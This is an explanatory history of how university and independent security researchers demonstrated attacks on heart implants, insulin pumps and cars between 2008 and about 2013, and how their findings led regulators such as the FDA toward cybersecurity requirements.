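# How independent security research on medical devices and vehicles became binding requirements

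## Background: how medical devices and cars are regulated, and what outside security researchers do

Independent security researchers, who are neither employed nor contracted by the manufacturer, test heart implants, insulin pumps, hospital equipment and cars for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The first demonstration on a heart implant came in 2008, when a university team sent a radio command to a defibrillator in a laboratory. By 2023, cybersecurity had become a legal condition of sale in both industries, under Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act for connected medical devices and under UN Regulation No. 155 for new vehicle models in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. Only legislatures and regulators could impose these requirements, and they did so through systems that governments had built decades earlier to deal with device failures and car crashes.

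### Vulnerabilities and physical harm

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product's software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use to make the product do something it should not. *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, distinguishes vulnerabilities from threats and risk. A threat is an event or person that could cause damage through the weakness. Risk combines how likely the damage is with how bad it would be. Threats can be accidental, such as stray energy from a shop's anti-theft gate, or intentional, and this distinction is central to much of the early history of device and car security.

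An implantable defibrillator sits in the patient's chest or abdomen, monitors the heart rhythm and delivers an electric pulse when the rhythm becomes abnormal. A doctor adjusts it with a specialised computer, called a programmer, and a wand held within inches of the patient that carries signals between the programmer and the implant. Some insulin pumps also use radio, to receive glucose readings from a sensor under the skin. Wireless commands let a doctor change the treatment without operating, but several experts told GAO that such devices had little or no ability to distinguish an authorised sender from anybody else. Someone who has worked out the format of the commands and has a suitable antenna can also send them, without touching the patient.

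Closing the gap is difficult. If an implant accepts commands only from people with the right credentials, an emergency doctor treating a patient away from home may be unable to adjust it in time. Encryption also drains the battery, and replacing the battery requires another operation, which carries its own risk. Two security researchers told GAO that encryption needed less energy than it once had, while other experts thought manufacturers avoided it partly because of the cost.

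In cars, a radio attack has to go through more steps to cause physical harm. A typical car had around 50 electronic control units in 2009 and between 70 and 100 by 2014, according to GAO's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016). These are small computers that run functions such as steering, braking and entertainment. Carmakers connect them with shared wiring, which saves a great deal of cable. The most common type is the controller area network, or CAN, which dates from 1985. Its designers wanted messages to arrive quickly and reliably, but they gave the control units no built-in way to check who sent them.

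A remote attack therefore goes in stages. The attacker finds an error in the software that handles the car's Bluetooth or cellular connection and uses it to take over the unit that runs that software. From there the attacker sends messages onto the internal network. If the brakes are on that network, or if another unit connects it to the one they are on, the brake controller receives what looks like an ordinary instruction and carries it out. Of the 32 industry figures GAO interviewed, 22 recommended keeping safety-critical systems on a separate network as far as possible, though some pointed out that a few messages usually have to pass between the networks.

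The kind of connection also affects how many people an attacker can reach. US rules have required a diagnostic port for emissions testing in every new passenger car since the 1996 model year. Anyone who plugs into it gets nearly unrestricted access to the car's internal networks, but has to be inside the car and can attack only one car at a time. A flaw in a cellular connection could in theory let an attacker anywhere in the world reach every vehicle with the same equipment. Of GAO's 32 interviewees, 23 considered remote attacks the most worrying for passengers.

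All of this evidence came from researchers' demonstrations. GAO found no documented case of a deliberate attack on an implant or insulin pump in real-world use by 2012, and no report by 2016 of anyone other than researchers attacking a car in a way that affected passengers' safety. Regulators who wanted to act therefore could not cite casualties from such attacks.

### What outside researchers do with a finding

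An outside researcher typically gets a product, records its radio traffic or extracts its software, works out how its commands are built, and tries to send ones the maker never meant outsiders to send. Attackers do much the same, but they differ from researchers in their purpose and in whether they tell the maker what they found.

Makers also test their own products, but cyber agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain acknowledged that internal work may miss things in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, still did not check them for cybersecurity vulnerabilities before sale in 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities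 in Medical Devices*. If outside researchers did not look for these vulnerabilities, there was a fair chance that nobody independent of the maker would.

Researchers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell. They can tell only the maker, which then fixes the product and informs at most its own customers, in the hope that attackers never hear of the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and makers handle such reports, notes that this can satisfy a researcher if the maker can reach every user, which is often impractical for widely sold products. Makers also like private disclosure because it avoids bad press, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the maker has fixed anything.

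Full disclosure is the other extreme. The researcher publishes everything, often including working attack code, and sometimes gives the maker no warning. Supporters argue that this lets customers protect themselves and demand a repair, and lets other researchers check the claim. Critics object that attackers can also read what is published. Some researchers reduce this risk by announcing that the flaw exists but withholding the technical details.

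Coordinated disclosure lies between these. The researcher reports the vulnerability to the maker, often through a public body, and publishes after there has been time to fix it. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a version in which the researcher and maker negotiate the publication date. CISA and its partners point out in their guide that a longer wait is not automatically safer, because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

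These arguments developed around ordinary software, where a fix can reach users quickly, and they apply less well to implants and cars. Some implants cannot accept a software update at all, and people in the auto industry told GAO that designing and producing a new vehicle takes about five years. A researcher who publishes early may put patients at risk when they have no remedy, but waiting for a complete fix may take years.

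### How the FDA regulates medical devices

Before a company can sell most significant medical devices in the United States, it must send the FDA a premarket submission, usually by one of two routes. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. Premarket approval is much more demanding because the maker must supply evidence, including any clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval, according to the Justice Department's brief to the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Few devices take this route. In 2005 the agency authorised 3,148 devices under 510(k) and granted 32 premarket approvals, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. The defibrillator and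 the insulin pump that researchers later attacked had both gone through premarket approval.

The FDA continues to regulate devices after they are sold. Makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device caused or contributed to, and the agency can require a maker to study how its product performs in use. Makers of devices with premarket approval must also file annual reports, which must include defects described in the scientific literature that they know about or reasonably should know about.

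A recall is the correction or removal of products already sold, and it can be a repair in the field instead of a return to the factory. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that makers usually carry out recalls voluntarily and that the agency orders one only in rare cases where a maker fails to act on a risk to health. The FDA described its powers in the same terms in January 2009.

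The FDA also publishes a great deal of guidance, which consists of recommendations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the FDA, and a company may take a different approach if it still complies with the law. A company waiting for approval still has reason to take the recommendations seriously, because reviewers can ask it for more information. A binding requirement, by contrast, is a duty in a statute, regulation or approval rule, and breaching it can keep a product off the market or bring a penalty.

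The FDA already had guidance on security in 2008. In 2005 it had issued *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* in response to viruses and worms that were getting into hospital equipment built on commercial software. In it the agency defined a vulnerability as an opportunity for unauthorised access to the network or the device, and said the device maker was responsible for the bought-in software as well as its own. It also explained that "should" in the guidance meant recommended, not required.

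The document rested on a binding rule, the FDA's quality-system regulation, which requires makers to analyse sources of information about their products and correct problems. The FDA considered vigilance about vulnerabilities part of that duty, but the duty was general, and the agency left makers wide discretion in meeting it. A security patch usually needed neither a new review nor a report to the FDA, because the agency regarded most patches as reducing the chance of a future problem rather than addressing a present risk to health. The guidance also covered only devices that contained off-the-shelf software and could connect to a network. An implant that ran its maker's own code and exchanged signals only with a programming device in the same room would seem to fall outside it.

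Injured patients can pressure device makers by suing them, but in February 2008 the Supreme Court limited such suits for the most closely reviewed devices. It held 8–1 that premarket approval shields a maker from state-law claims, such as negligent design or testing, that would add to or differ from federal requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Pressure on the makers of these devices then depended more on what the FDA chose to ask of them.

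### How governments regulate cars

Under the US system of self-certification, carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the government does not approve a model for safety before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks compliance afterwards. *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office, explains that the agency buys a selection of new vehicles from dealers each year and has contract laboratories test them. If a vehicle appears to fail, the office investigates, and the carmaker can examine the vehicle and question the laboratory staff. The office may then tell the company that a recall is indicated. If the company does nothing, the case can go to the agency's lawyers, a public hearing and a final decision.

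That procedure requires a standard that the car can fail, and Congress set conditions for such standards. Under the United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) chapter, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. A brake standard easily meets these conditions because a laboratory can measure stopping distance. It is much less clear what a laboratory should measure to show that a car will resist an attack nobody has thought of yet.

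NHTSA can also act without relying on a standard, because the same chapter provides for notices and remedies when a vehicle has a safety defect. Congress defined a defect loosely, as including any defect in performance, construction, components or material, and defined vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. An error in a car's cellular software might well qualify, but the wording leaves open whether it does when the car works perfectly until a criminal interferes. Carmakers also lacked the protection that the Supreme Court gave to makers of approved medical devices, since the United States Code allows common-law claims even over a vehicle that meets every standard.

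Most of Europe, Japan and a number of other countries instead use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. The international framework is a UN treaty known as the 1958 Agreement, which governments administer through WP.29, a forum in Geneva. *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019), a handbook from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), explains how the forum works. In 2019 the Agreement had 56 parties and 149 regulations, covering subjects from lighting to crash protection.

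Each party chooses which regulations to apply. Once it applies one, it must accept approvals that any other party has granted under the same regulation, and it can turn away vehicles without such approval. The system appeals to carmakers because they can test a model in one country and sell it in many. But a carmaker that ignores a new regulation can be shut out of a large part of the world market. Under the text in force since 2017, a new regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present and voting, and it fails if more than a fifth of all parties object within six months.

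The Agreement is open in principle to countries that use self-certification, in which the maker vouches for its products "without any preliminary administrative control", in the words of UNECE's text of the treaty. The United States has stayed with a separate 1998 treaty, whose members adopt global technical regulations by consensus and then put them through their own national rulemaking. A vote in Geneva therefore has no direct effect on what an American carmaker may sell.

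### The position in 2008

Regulators of both industries had long been used to considering what might go wrong by chance, including accidental interference. Concern that electromagnetic energy could affect pacemakers goes back to the late 1960s, and in the late 1990s the FDA learned that anti-theft systems and metal detectors could make implanted nerve stimulators jolt patients. In each case the agency and the manufacturers responded with advice or guidance.

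That habit shows in the FDA's formal reviews, from 2001 and 2006, of the defibrillator and the insulin pump that researchers later attacked. GAO checked the two review files against eight areas of security practice and found that the FDA had considered accidental threats in four, including software testing and access control, but intentional threats in none. GAO warned against generalising from two files, but FDA officials told the auditors that they had not generally considered deliberate attacks at the time because they did not think them reasonable or likely. They compared the problem to a scalpel, saying that the agency reviews it for its intended use in a clinic and cannot control what happens if someone uses it as a weapon.

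The FDA considered access to the defibrillator adequately controlled because the implant, wand and programmer had to work together and the wand had to be within inches of the patient. These conditions are a sound safeguard against careless changes to the settings, but they offer little protection against someone who builds a transmitter.

The reporting channels had the same gap. Ten of the codes in the FDA's adverse event database could indicate a security problem, but by April 2012 a search on those codes had found no reports involving an active implant. The database collects reports of things that have happened to patients, so it was not set up to record laboratory demonstrations, which harm no one. Manufacturers' annual reports might have included the 2008 attack, since they must mention defects described in the literature. But GAO found that the defibrillator maker's reports cited published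 work on electromagnetic interference and did not mention the attack.

There was even less cybersecurity regulation for vehicles. NHTSA began research specifically on cybersecurity only in 2011. When it revised its public list of safety standards in March 2013, the closest to a security requirement was Standard 114, on theft protection. In March 2016, according to GAO, the agency was still preparing guidance on when a vulnerability should count as a safety defect. WP.29 set up its working party on automated and connected vehicles in 2018.

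In 2008, an outside researcher could show that a stranger was able to stop a heart device from working properly, and no rule required the maker, the FDA or anyone else to act on the finding. The agencies could refuse an application, press for a recall or write a new standard, and those powers might have covered such a case. But the agencies had not settled whether deliberate attacks were their responsibility, and they had no security requirement to judge a product against.

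## 2008 to 2011: university teams take control of a heart implant and a car

Much of the early evidence that outsiders could take over implants and cars came from three university studies, published in 2008, 2010 and 2011. Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington worked on all three, first with a cardiologist and computer scientists in Massachusetts and then with a group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) led by Stefan Savage. The heart researchers named the product they had attacked and the car researchers left the maker's name out of their papers, but neither choice led to a new requirement at the time.

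### The defibrillator study

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested one heart implant model, the Medtronic Maximo DR, which went on sale in the United States in 2003. The team included William Maisel, a Harvard cardiologist and FDA consultant. Surgeons had implanted more than 2.6 million pacemakers and defibrillators in American patients between 1990 and 2002, but the researchers knew of no rigorous public study of a real device's security.

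Their main tool was a software radio, which a program can set to receive or send many kinds of signal. They also had an oscilloscope, a commercial programmer of the type doctors use, and several antennas, one of them from a pacemaker removed from a patient. To work out how the implant coded its data, they stored a patient name consisting only of the letter A and looked for the repeated pattern in the signal.

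They found no encryption, so the implant and the programmer exchanged the patient's name, date of birth, medical ID number and history in readable form, along with the doctor's name and phone number. The team used invented patients. The implant also broadcast live heart readings whenever a strong enough magnet came near it, such as the one in the programmer's wand, which a doctor holds to the patient's chest.

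The implant did not check who was sending it commands either. The researchers recorded the programmer's signals during a normal session, switched the programmer off and replayed the recording through the software radio. They did not need to understand the whole command language to do this. They changed the stored patient name, reset the clock and, after up to 24 attempts, turned off all the treatments they had enabled. With those treatments off, the implant would not have responded to a dangerous heart rhythm.

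The most alarming result involved a test that doctors run during surgery. They have the new implant deliver a small shock that disturbs the heart rhythm, to confirm that it detects and corrects the problem. With its treatments switched off, the implant would not correct the rhythm, so the programmer's software makes it hard for a doctor to give the test shock by accident. The implant itself had no such safeguard. When the researchers replayed the command with the treatments off, the device delivered the shock, into a resistor instead of a heart. The replayed shocks averaged about 138 volts, practically the same as the genuine ones. The researchers concluded that an implant should not rely on outside equipment to enforce its safety rules.

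The study also undercut the FDA's assumption that the wand controlled access to the device. The wand contains a magnet, but every replayed command worked with or without a magnet nearby. The researchers attacked from a few centimetres away and did not test greater distances. They tried each recording only on the implant it came from. They also suspected that an attacker could drain the battery by keeping the implant transmitting, but did not measure how much power this would use.

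### Defences that did not use the battery

Halperin and colleagues proposed three defences, all powered by the energy in incoming radio signals so that an attacker could not use them to drain the implant's battery. The simplest was a buzzer that warns the patient when someone is communicating with the implant. To imitate a human chest, the researchers placed their prototype on packed ground beef and covered it with a centimetre of bacon. They could still easily hear the buzzer from a metre away. Although the buzzer does not stop an attack, it leaves the implant accessible to doctors in an emergency.

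The second defence would make the programmer prove its identity. The implant sends a number that changes each time, and the programmer must return an answer that it can calculate only with a secret key. An old recording fails because it contains the answer to an earlier number. The prototype ran the calculation reliably on harvested power, although it used a fixed number for simplicity. In the third defence, the implant sends a new key as a sound that the patient can hear and feel, but that only a microphone touching the patient's skin can pick up.

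The researchers acknowledged a serious practical difficulty with the second defence. Every hospital and ambulance that might treat the patient would need equipment containing the secret key, and a thief who extracted it from one machine could use it against many implants. The researchers left key management as an open problem and did not build any of the defences into a real implant. In 2008, the paper therefore gave regulators convincing proof of the vulnerability but no finished remedy to require.

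The team left out details that would have let readers copy the attacks. Unlike most academic security researchers, it also did not describe how someone might use them against a patient, and it said it knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. Newspapers still covered the work, and the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Hacking Medical Devices* that the New York Times account contained "only a little bit of hyperbole". Medtronic did not mention the attack in its annual reports to the FDA, despite the publicity and the fact that the product had been named.

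### How a car's internal network works

The car research began with the internal network. The control units in a modern car must share information so that, for example, the radio can get louder as the car speeds up or the seat belts can tighten before a crash. Every unit on a CAN wire receives every message and uses an identifier in it to determine whether the message is relevant. The identifier does not prove who sent the message, so a hijacked radio could send commands to the brakes.

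Most cars have several of these networks, joined by a few units that connect to more than one. People in the industry told the researchers that carmakers often separated the networks for bandwidth and ease of integration. The researchers had first assumed that the purpose was security, to keep the brakes and engine away from less important parts. The separation gave little protection, because an attacker on one network could reprogram a connecting unit through that network and use it to send messages to the other.

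In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010) tested attacks on a complete car, using a laptop connected to its diagnostic port. They examined some components on a laboratory bench, then tested the car while it stood still, raising it on jack stands when the wheels had to turn. Finally, they drove it on a closed runway. They could control the lights, locks and engine, and could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. On the runway, they released the brakes, and the driver could not apply them with the pedal.

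Critics objected that an attacker who could get inside the car to plug something in could just as well cut the brake lines. The researchers accepted this as a fair point. In a UCSD Jacobs School news release, they advised that owners "should not be overly concerned at this time", since an attack took considerable skill and they knew of nobody trying one. But they called the work a wake-up call for the industry, because future cars would have more computer control and more wireless connections.

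### Attacks without touching the car

The same group answered the objection a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011). They studied what an attacker could do through a compact disc, a mechanic's equipment, Bluetooth or the car's built-in cellular phone, and excluded any attack in which the attacker personally connects to the car. The car was an ordinary mid-priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. Its maker had produced between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model that year.

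Every route the researchers examined in depth gave them control of all the car's computer systems, which in this model did not include the steering. They estimated that some routes would be much more useful to an attacker than others.

| Route into the car | Could the driver or mechanic notice? | Scale of attack | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc that replaces the media player's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
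| Disc containing an altered song | Yes, as a disc that seems faulty | Medium | Medium to high |
| Wireless commands to a mechanic's diagnostic tool | No | Small | Low |
| Malicious code planted in the diagnostic tool | No | Spreads from tool to tool | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the driver's own phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, by guessing the pairing code | No | Small | Low to medium |
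| Phone call to the car | No | Large | Medium to high |

The media player had two flaws. A leftover update function would install software from a specially prepared disc unless the driver pressed the right button, without properly checking where the software came from. The player also failed to check the length of some of the data in music files. This kind of error, called a buffer overflow, lets data that doesn't fit in the memory set aside for it overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and can let an attacker run their own code. The researchers made a song that played normally on a computer but sent messages onto the car's internal network when played in the car.

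Mechanics use a diagnostic tool that plugs into the car and communicates with a computer over the workshop's wireless network. This tool accepted commands from any computer on that network without a password or other proof of identity. It also didn't check the settings it received, so an attacker could install software on it. The tool would then infect each car a mechanic connected it to. The team wrote a program that also spread by itself from one tool to the next, so an attacker who got into one workshop could eventually reach cars serviced in others.

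The car's Bluetooth software also failed to check the length of incoming data. Only a device paired with the car could exploit this flaw. The researchers built a malicious app that could do so from the driver's own paired phone. An attacker could also pair their own device by guessing the pairing code, because the car answered pairing requests even when the driver had not started pairing, and it set no limit on wrong guesses. Guessing the code took about 10 hours on average with the engine running. Three trials took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours, and 15 minutes.

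The attack by phone call was the most important result because it worked at any distance. The car had a telematics unit, a computer with its own cellular connection that could call for help after a crash. It sent essential data as sounds over an ordinary voice call, because voice coverage extended further than data coverage. Callers had to prove their identity by answering a challenge, but mistakes in the code made the unit accept a wrong answer to roughly one in every 256 challenges. The car also allowed repeated failed calls, so an attacker who kept calling would eventually get through.

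Once past that check, the caller could exploit another buffer overflow. The modem software, bought from a supplier, allowed messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code connecting it to the rest of the unit was written for messages of no more than about 100. The unit could also connect to any address on the internet, so the researchers had it download the rest of their program. Because the unit was connected to all of the car's internal networks, they could then reach the brakes without bypassing any other protection. They repeated the attack by dialling the car from an office phone and playing a recording from an iPod into the mouthpiece.

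The researchers then took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command. They also unlocked the doors of their own car, started the engine and disabled the anti-theft system so that an accomplice could drive it, and they recorded conversations through its hands-free microphone. They considered theft and eavesdropping the more realistic uses of such attacks. They called scenarios such as terrorists disabling the brakes of many cars at once highly speculative, because they knew of no attacks outside research.

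Checkoway and colleagues also attributed the recurring mistakes to the way carmakers bought computer parts. Nearly all the flaws were at points where code from one organisation met code from another. Carmakers wrote a specification and paid a supplier to meet it, much as they did for mechanical parts, and often never saw the source code. Suppliers could test their own parts, but mistakes that appeared only when the parts were combined were hard for anyone to find. Savage later said that no party had all of a car's source code, according to UCSD CNS's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*.

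Most of the remedies were well known from desktop computers. The paper recommended, for instance, that a car refuse to pair until the driver starts the process, and that it use an incoming call only as a signal to call back. A rule could have required much of this in 2011, but repairing cars that people already owned was a harder problem.

### General Motors' five-year fix

The car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and the telematics system was General Motors' OnStar, as WIRED reported in September 2015. The researchers had privately told GM and NHTSA about the attack in the spring of 2010. They gave their attack code only to GM and did not reveal the make or model even when they briefed other government and military agencies.

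GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar but did not at first update the units already on the road. Instead, in 2011 it had Verizon, its cellular provider, block those units from connecting to any server that GM had not approved. The block was meant to stop the last stage of the attack, when the car downloads the attackers' program, but it left the faulty code in the car. The block also failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts, when the test car registered with the network in a way that let it connect to any server, and the attack worked again. An attacker could have dialled thousands of numbers to find cars in that condition.

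The researchers told GM within a few months of finding the problem, and GM said it adjusted the block. They could still demonstrate the attack for a PBS documentary in 2012 and for the CBS programme 60 Minutes in late 2014, with tape over the car's logos. GM sent a software update over the cellular network to millions of cars between November 2014 and early 2015. Stephen Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles were on the road until then.

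To explain the delay, Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, told WIRED that five years earlier "the organization was not structured optimally to fully address the concern". He also said GM had found a way to send updates to a system that was not necessarily designed to receive them. This surprised the researchers, who had believed that every car would have to go to a dealer, probably as part of a recall. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay was technical and how much came from a lack of urgency, but the update did show that a remote repair was possible on the old hardware.

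Savage defended the original decision to keep the maker's name secret. He argued that even a partial account might have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM had no way to protect drivers, and that the subject was new to regulators, suppliers and carmakers. He had seen no evidence that anyone else discovered the attack in those five years, though he could not rule out that a capable government had quietly used it. Karl Koscher told Softpedia, for *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*, that the team had thought the industry could not produce a quick fix.

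Both later had doubts. Koscher came to favour going public after watching GM take almost five years. Savage said he might choose differently with a new finding, because carmakers could no longer claim ignorance. The group had already changed its practice by then. *Fast and Vulnerable* (Foster, Prudhomme and colleagues, 2015) showed that attackers could reach a car through a plug-in tracking device, and it named the device's manufacturer. Charlie Miller, one of two researchers who publicly hacked a Jeep that summer, said they had chosen publicity partly because the academics' work had not had the impact they wanted.

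The OnStar case is good evidence that private reporting can leave a known danger in place for years. It is weaker evidence that naming GM in 2010 would have led to a faster repair, since the company had no established way to update the cars and the researchers expected each one to need a dealer visit. Naming GM might have created enough public pressure to force those visits, or it might have helped attackers exploit the flaw before it was repaired. NHTSA knew of the attack from the start but had no settled basis for acting on it. Because the maker's name was secret, owners and members of Congress could not ask why there had been no recall.

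The research did have other effects. An early version of the 2011 paper went to a National Academy of Sciences committee studying electronic vehicle controls and unintended acceleration, according to the *FAQ* published by CAESS, the two universities' joint car security centre. By 2015 GM had a senior executive responsible for product cybersecurity, and that July it took two days to issue a fix for a flaw reported in its OnStar phone app. Savage said in January 2016 that every carmaker either had remote updates or would soon announce them, because "the cost of not having it is just too great".

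## 2011 to 2014: insulin pump demonstrations and the first FDA cybersecurity guidance

In 2011, medical device security research moved from university laboratories to hacker conferences, where speakers demonstrated attacks on insulin pumps. One of the speakers wore a pump himself, and within two weeks of his talk, two members of Congress had asked for an investigation. Less than two years later, the FDA published its first draft guidance on the cybersecurity information a premarket submission should contain.

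### Attacks on insulin pumps

An insulin pump gives a person with diabetes small doses of insulin through the day and larger ones at meals. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to kill. Many pumps receive radio commands from a handheld remote control. Some also receive readings from a glucose sensor, which gives an attacker a second radio link to target.

Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011), in *Hijacking an insulin pump*, attacked a popular insulin pump system using public information and off-the-shelf hardware. By eavesdropping, they learned the device's type and PIN and the patient's glucose level, according to *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (2020). They could then imitate the remote control to stop the insulin, restart it or order an immediate dose. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017) describes another attack from the same study, in which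 the attacker sends the pump a false glucose reading, leading the patient to inject the wrong amount of insulin.

The team also proposed defences. One used changing codes, as car keys and garage doors do, to block the kind of replay attack that had worked on the defibrillator. Another sent the signals across the patient's skin instead of through the air. Both would have required changes to the pump. By 2012 the team had a prototype that required no such changes, according to Purdue University's *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking*. It was a separate device that monitored the radio traffic and jammed suspicious commands. The prototype was too big to wear, but a finished version might hang from a necklace or sit inside a phone.

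Jay Radcliffe, a security specialist, tested the insulin pump and glucose monitor that he used for his own diabetes. He presented the results at Black Hat in August 2011, in *Hacking Medical Devices for Fun and Insulin*. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacking Human Body SCADA System*, he found the monitor's radio frequency in technical details that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes manufacturers disclose, and learned more from patents.

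Robertson (2011) reported in *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, an Associated Press story, that an attacker could use a USB device sold on eBay to make the pump respond to someone else's remote control. The attacker had to be within a couple of hundred feet of the pump and know its six-digit identification number. Radcliffe thought someone could guess the number by trying the possibilities or get it by tricking the wearer.

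Radcliffe's attack on the glucose monitor was cruder. He had not decoded the sensor's signal, but he could override it with a stronger one so that the monitor kept showing old readings. This worked on two different monitors, and he said it might work from half a mile away with a powerful antenna. eWeek's *Diabetic Black Hat Researcher Hacks Insulin Pump* (2011) gave half a mile as the range for controlling the pump, which made the finding sound worse than it was.

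Radcliffe spoke to the press before he told the manufacturers. He did not name them at first, partly out of concern for his own safety, and planned to contact them after the talk. Medtronic, which he named later that month as the pump's maker, objected that he had held both the pump and the remote in his hands and had deliberately switched on the wireless feature, according to MassDevice (2011). Medtronic argued that a hacker could not reasonably expect that kind of access.

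### Barnaby Jack's demonstrations

Barnaby Jack answered part of Medtronic's objection in October 2011. Jack worked for the antivirus company McAfee and was already famous for making a cash machine dispense money on stage. His equipment searched for nearby pumps and collected their identification numbers wirelessly, so he did not need to have handled a pump or know anything about its owner. RAPS's *Standards Board Warns of Potential Device Hacking* quotes him as saying, "We can influence any pump within a 300ft range."

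He told The Washington Times (2011) that he could make a pump dispense insulin until it was empty. A typical pump holds about 300 units, far more than a lethal dose for most people. The American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012) describes how he repeated the attack in early 2012 on a pump strapped to a mannequin at a San Francisco conference. The pump was again a Medtronic product, according to MPO's *Wireless Medical Device Hacking Preventable* (2012). This time the company asked software security experts to examine its pumps.

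Jack then turned to heart implants, which he considered "far behind insulin pumps" in security. In October 2012, at a conference in Melbourne, he showed a video in which he used a laptop to make an implant deliver an 830-volt shock. The implant returned its serial and model numbers when sent a particular command, and he needed only those numbers to control it. The press reported a range of 30 to 50 feet.

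Jack's pacemaker attack was important because of its range. Halperin and colleagues had worked from a few centimetres away, and the FDA had relied on the wand having to be close to the patient. But Jack named no manufacturer and published no paper, so other researchers could check little of his work, and the attack is much weaker evidence than the 2008 study. He died in July 2013, a week before he was due to give another talk on implants. His claims about pumps did gain credibility in 2019, when Medtronic recalled some models because a stranger nearby could change the insulin dose.

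### Congress and the GAO report

On 15 August 2011, eleven days after Radcliffe's talk, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey wrote to GAO. They did so partly because of the pump demonstration, according to Markey's website, as reported by Nafziger (2011) in *Lawmakers spooked by insulin pump hack*.

The letter was mostly about whether the FCC, which manages the radio spectrum, was making sure that wireless devices were safe and did not interfere with other equipment, according to MobiHealthNews' *Congress*. It mentioned the FDA mainly as an agency the FCC should coordinate with. But when GAO finished its audit a year later, its report was about the FDA.

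FDA officials told GAO's auditors that their approach had changed since the reviews of 2001 and 2006, and as evidence gave them the file on a defibrillator reviewed in 2012. GAO found that this review covered five of its eight areas of security practice, up from four in the earlier ones. But GAO found no sign of security-specific testing, such as fuzzing, in which testers feed a device random data to expose errors. The FDA reviewers also still hadn't considered deliberate attacks, although researchers had published one on a defibrillator four years earlier.

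The FDA was planning a wider review of how it evaluated software, with a contractor comparing its methods to those used in aviation and nuclear power. GAO pointed out that the plan did not mention malicious software, security patches or security testing. It recommended that the FDA:

- look harder at how makers identify and reduce both accidental and deliberate threats before approval;
- use the resources of other agencies, such as the government's public database of known vulnerabilities;
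- use its monitoring of devices already on sale to find and investigate security problems;
- set dates for doing all this.

The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed with GAO's recommendation in August 2012. Its reply described work with other agencies on standards and a plan to better monitor devices in use, but much of this was already under way. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, and its list of the FDA's steps begins with the draft guidance of June 2013. AISHealth described the same sequence at the time, from the conference demonstrations to the GAO report and then the FDA's recommendations.

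### The advisory board's warning

Security research on medical devices was also reaching the government by a second route before Radcliffe's talk. In July 2011, Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who had worked on the 2008 defibrillator study, briefed the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board on medical devices. Congress had created the board in 1987 to advise on the security of government information systems.

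On 30 March 2012 the board warned the White House budget office in a letter that "no one agency has primary responsibility from Congress" for the cybersecurity of medical devices (quoted in Gaffney, 2013, *Federal Board*). The FDA approved the devices, Medicare paid for many of them, military and veterans' hospitals used them, and the Department of Homeland Security handled vulnerability reports. The board wanted the government to give one agency, "such as FDA", authority over security before and after sale. It also wanted security features switched on when a hospital bought a device, so that staff would not have to download software to reach an acceptable standard.

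The letter had no legal force, and Congress did not write cybersecurity duties for device makers into law for another ten years. But the letter described the gap accurately, and the FDA gradually filled it. By December 2023, GAO said the FDA had primary responsibility for device cybersecurity, according to *Government Accountability Office urges CISA, FDA to update agreement* (Livesay, 2024). Fu had also moved closer to the regulators. In a talk, Fu (2012) listed himself as a member of the board and an FDA visiting scientist, but he was still correcting the belief that FDA rules prevented software updates.

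### Built-in passwords in 300 devices

These demonstrations concerned a handful of products, so a maker could treat each one as an isolated fault. That became harder when Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, then at the security company Cylance, found built-in passwords in about 300 medical devices from around 40 companies. The devices included ventilators, anaesthesia machines, drug pumps, patient monitors and external defibrillators.

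A manufacturer builds a hard-coded password into a device so that its technicians can service any unit. The hospital usually cannot change the password and often does not know it exists. Anyone who finds it in one unit's software may be able to use it on other units of the same model, and could then change critical settings or replace the software that runs the device.

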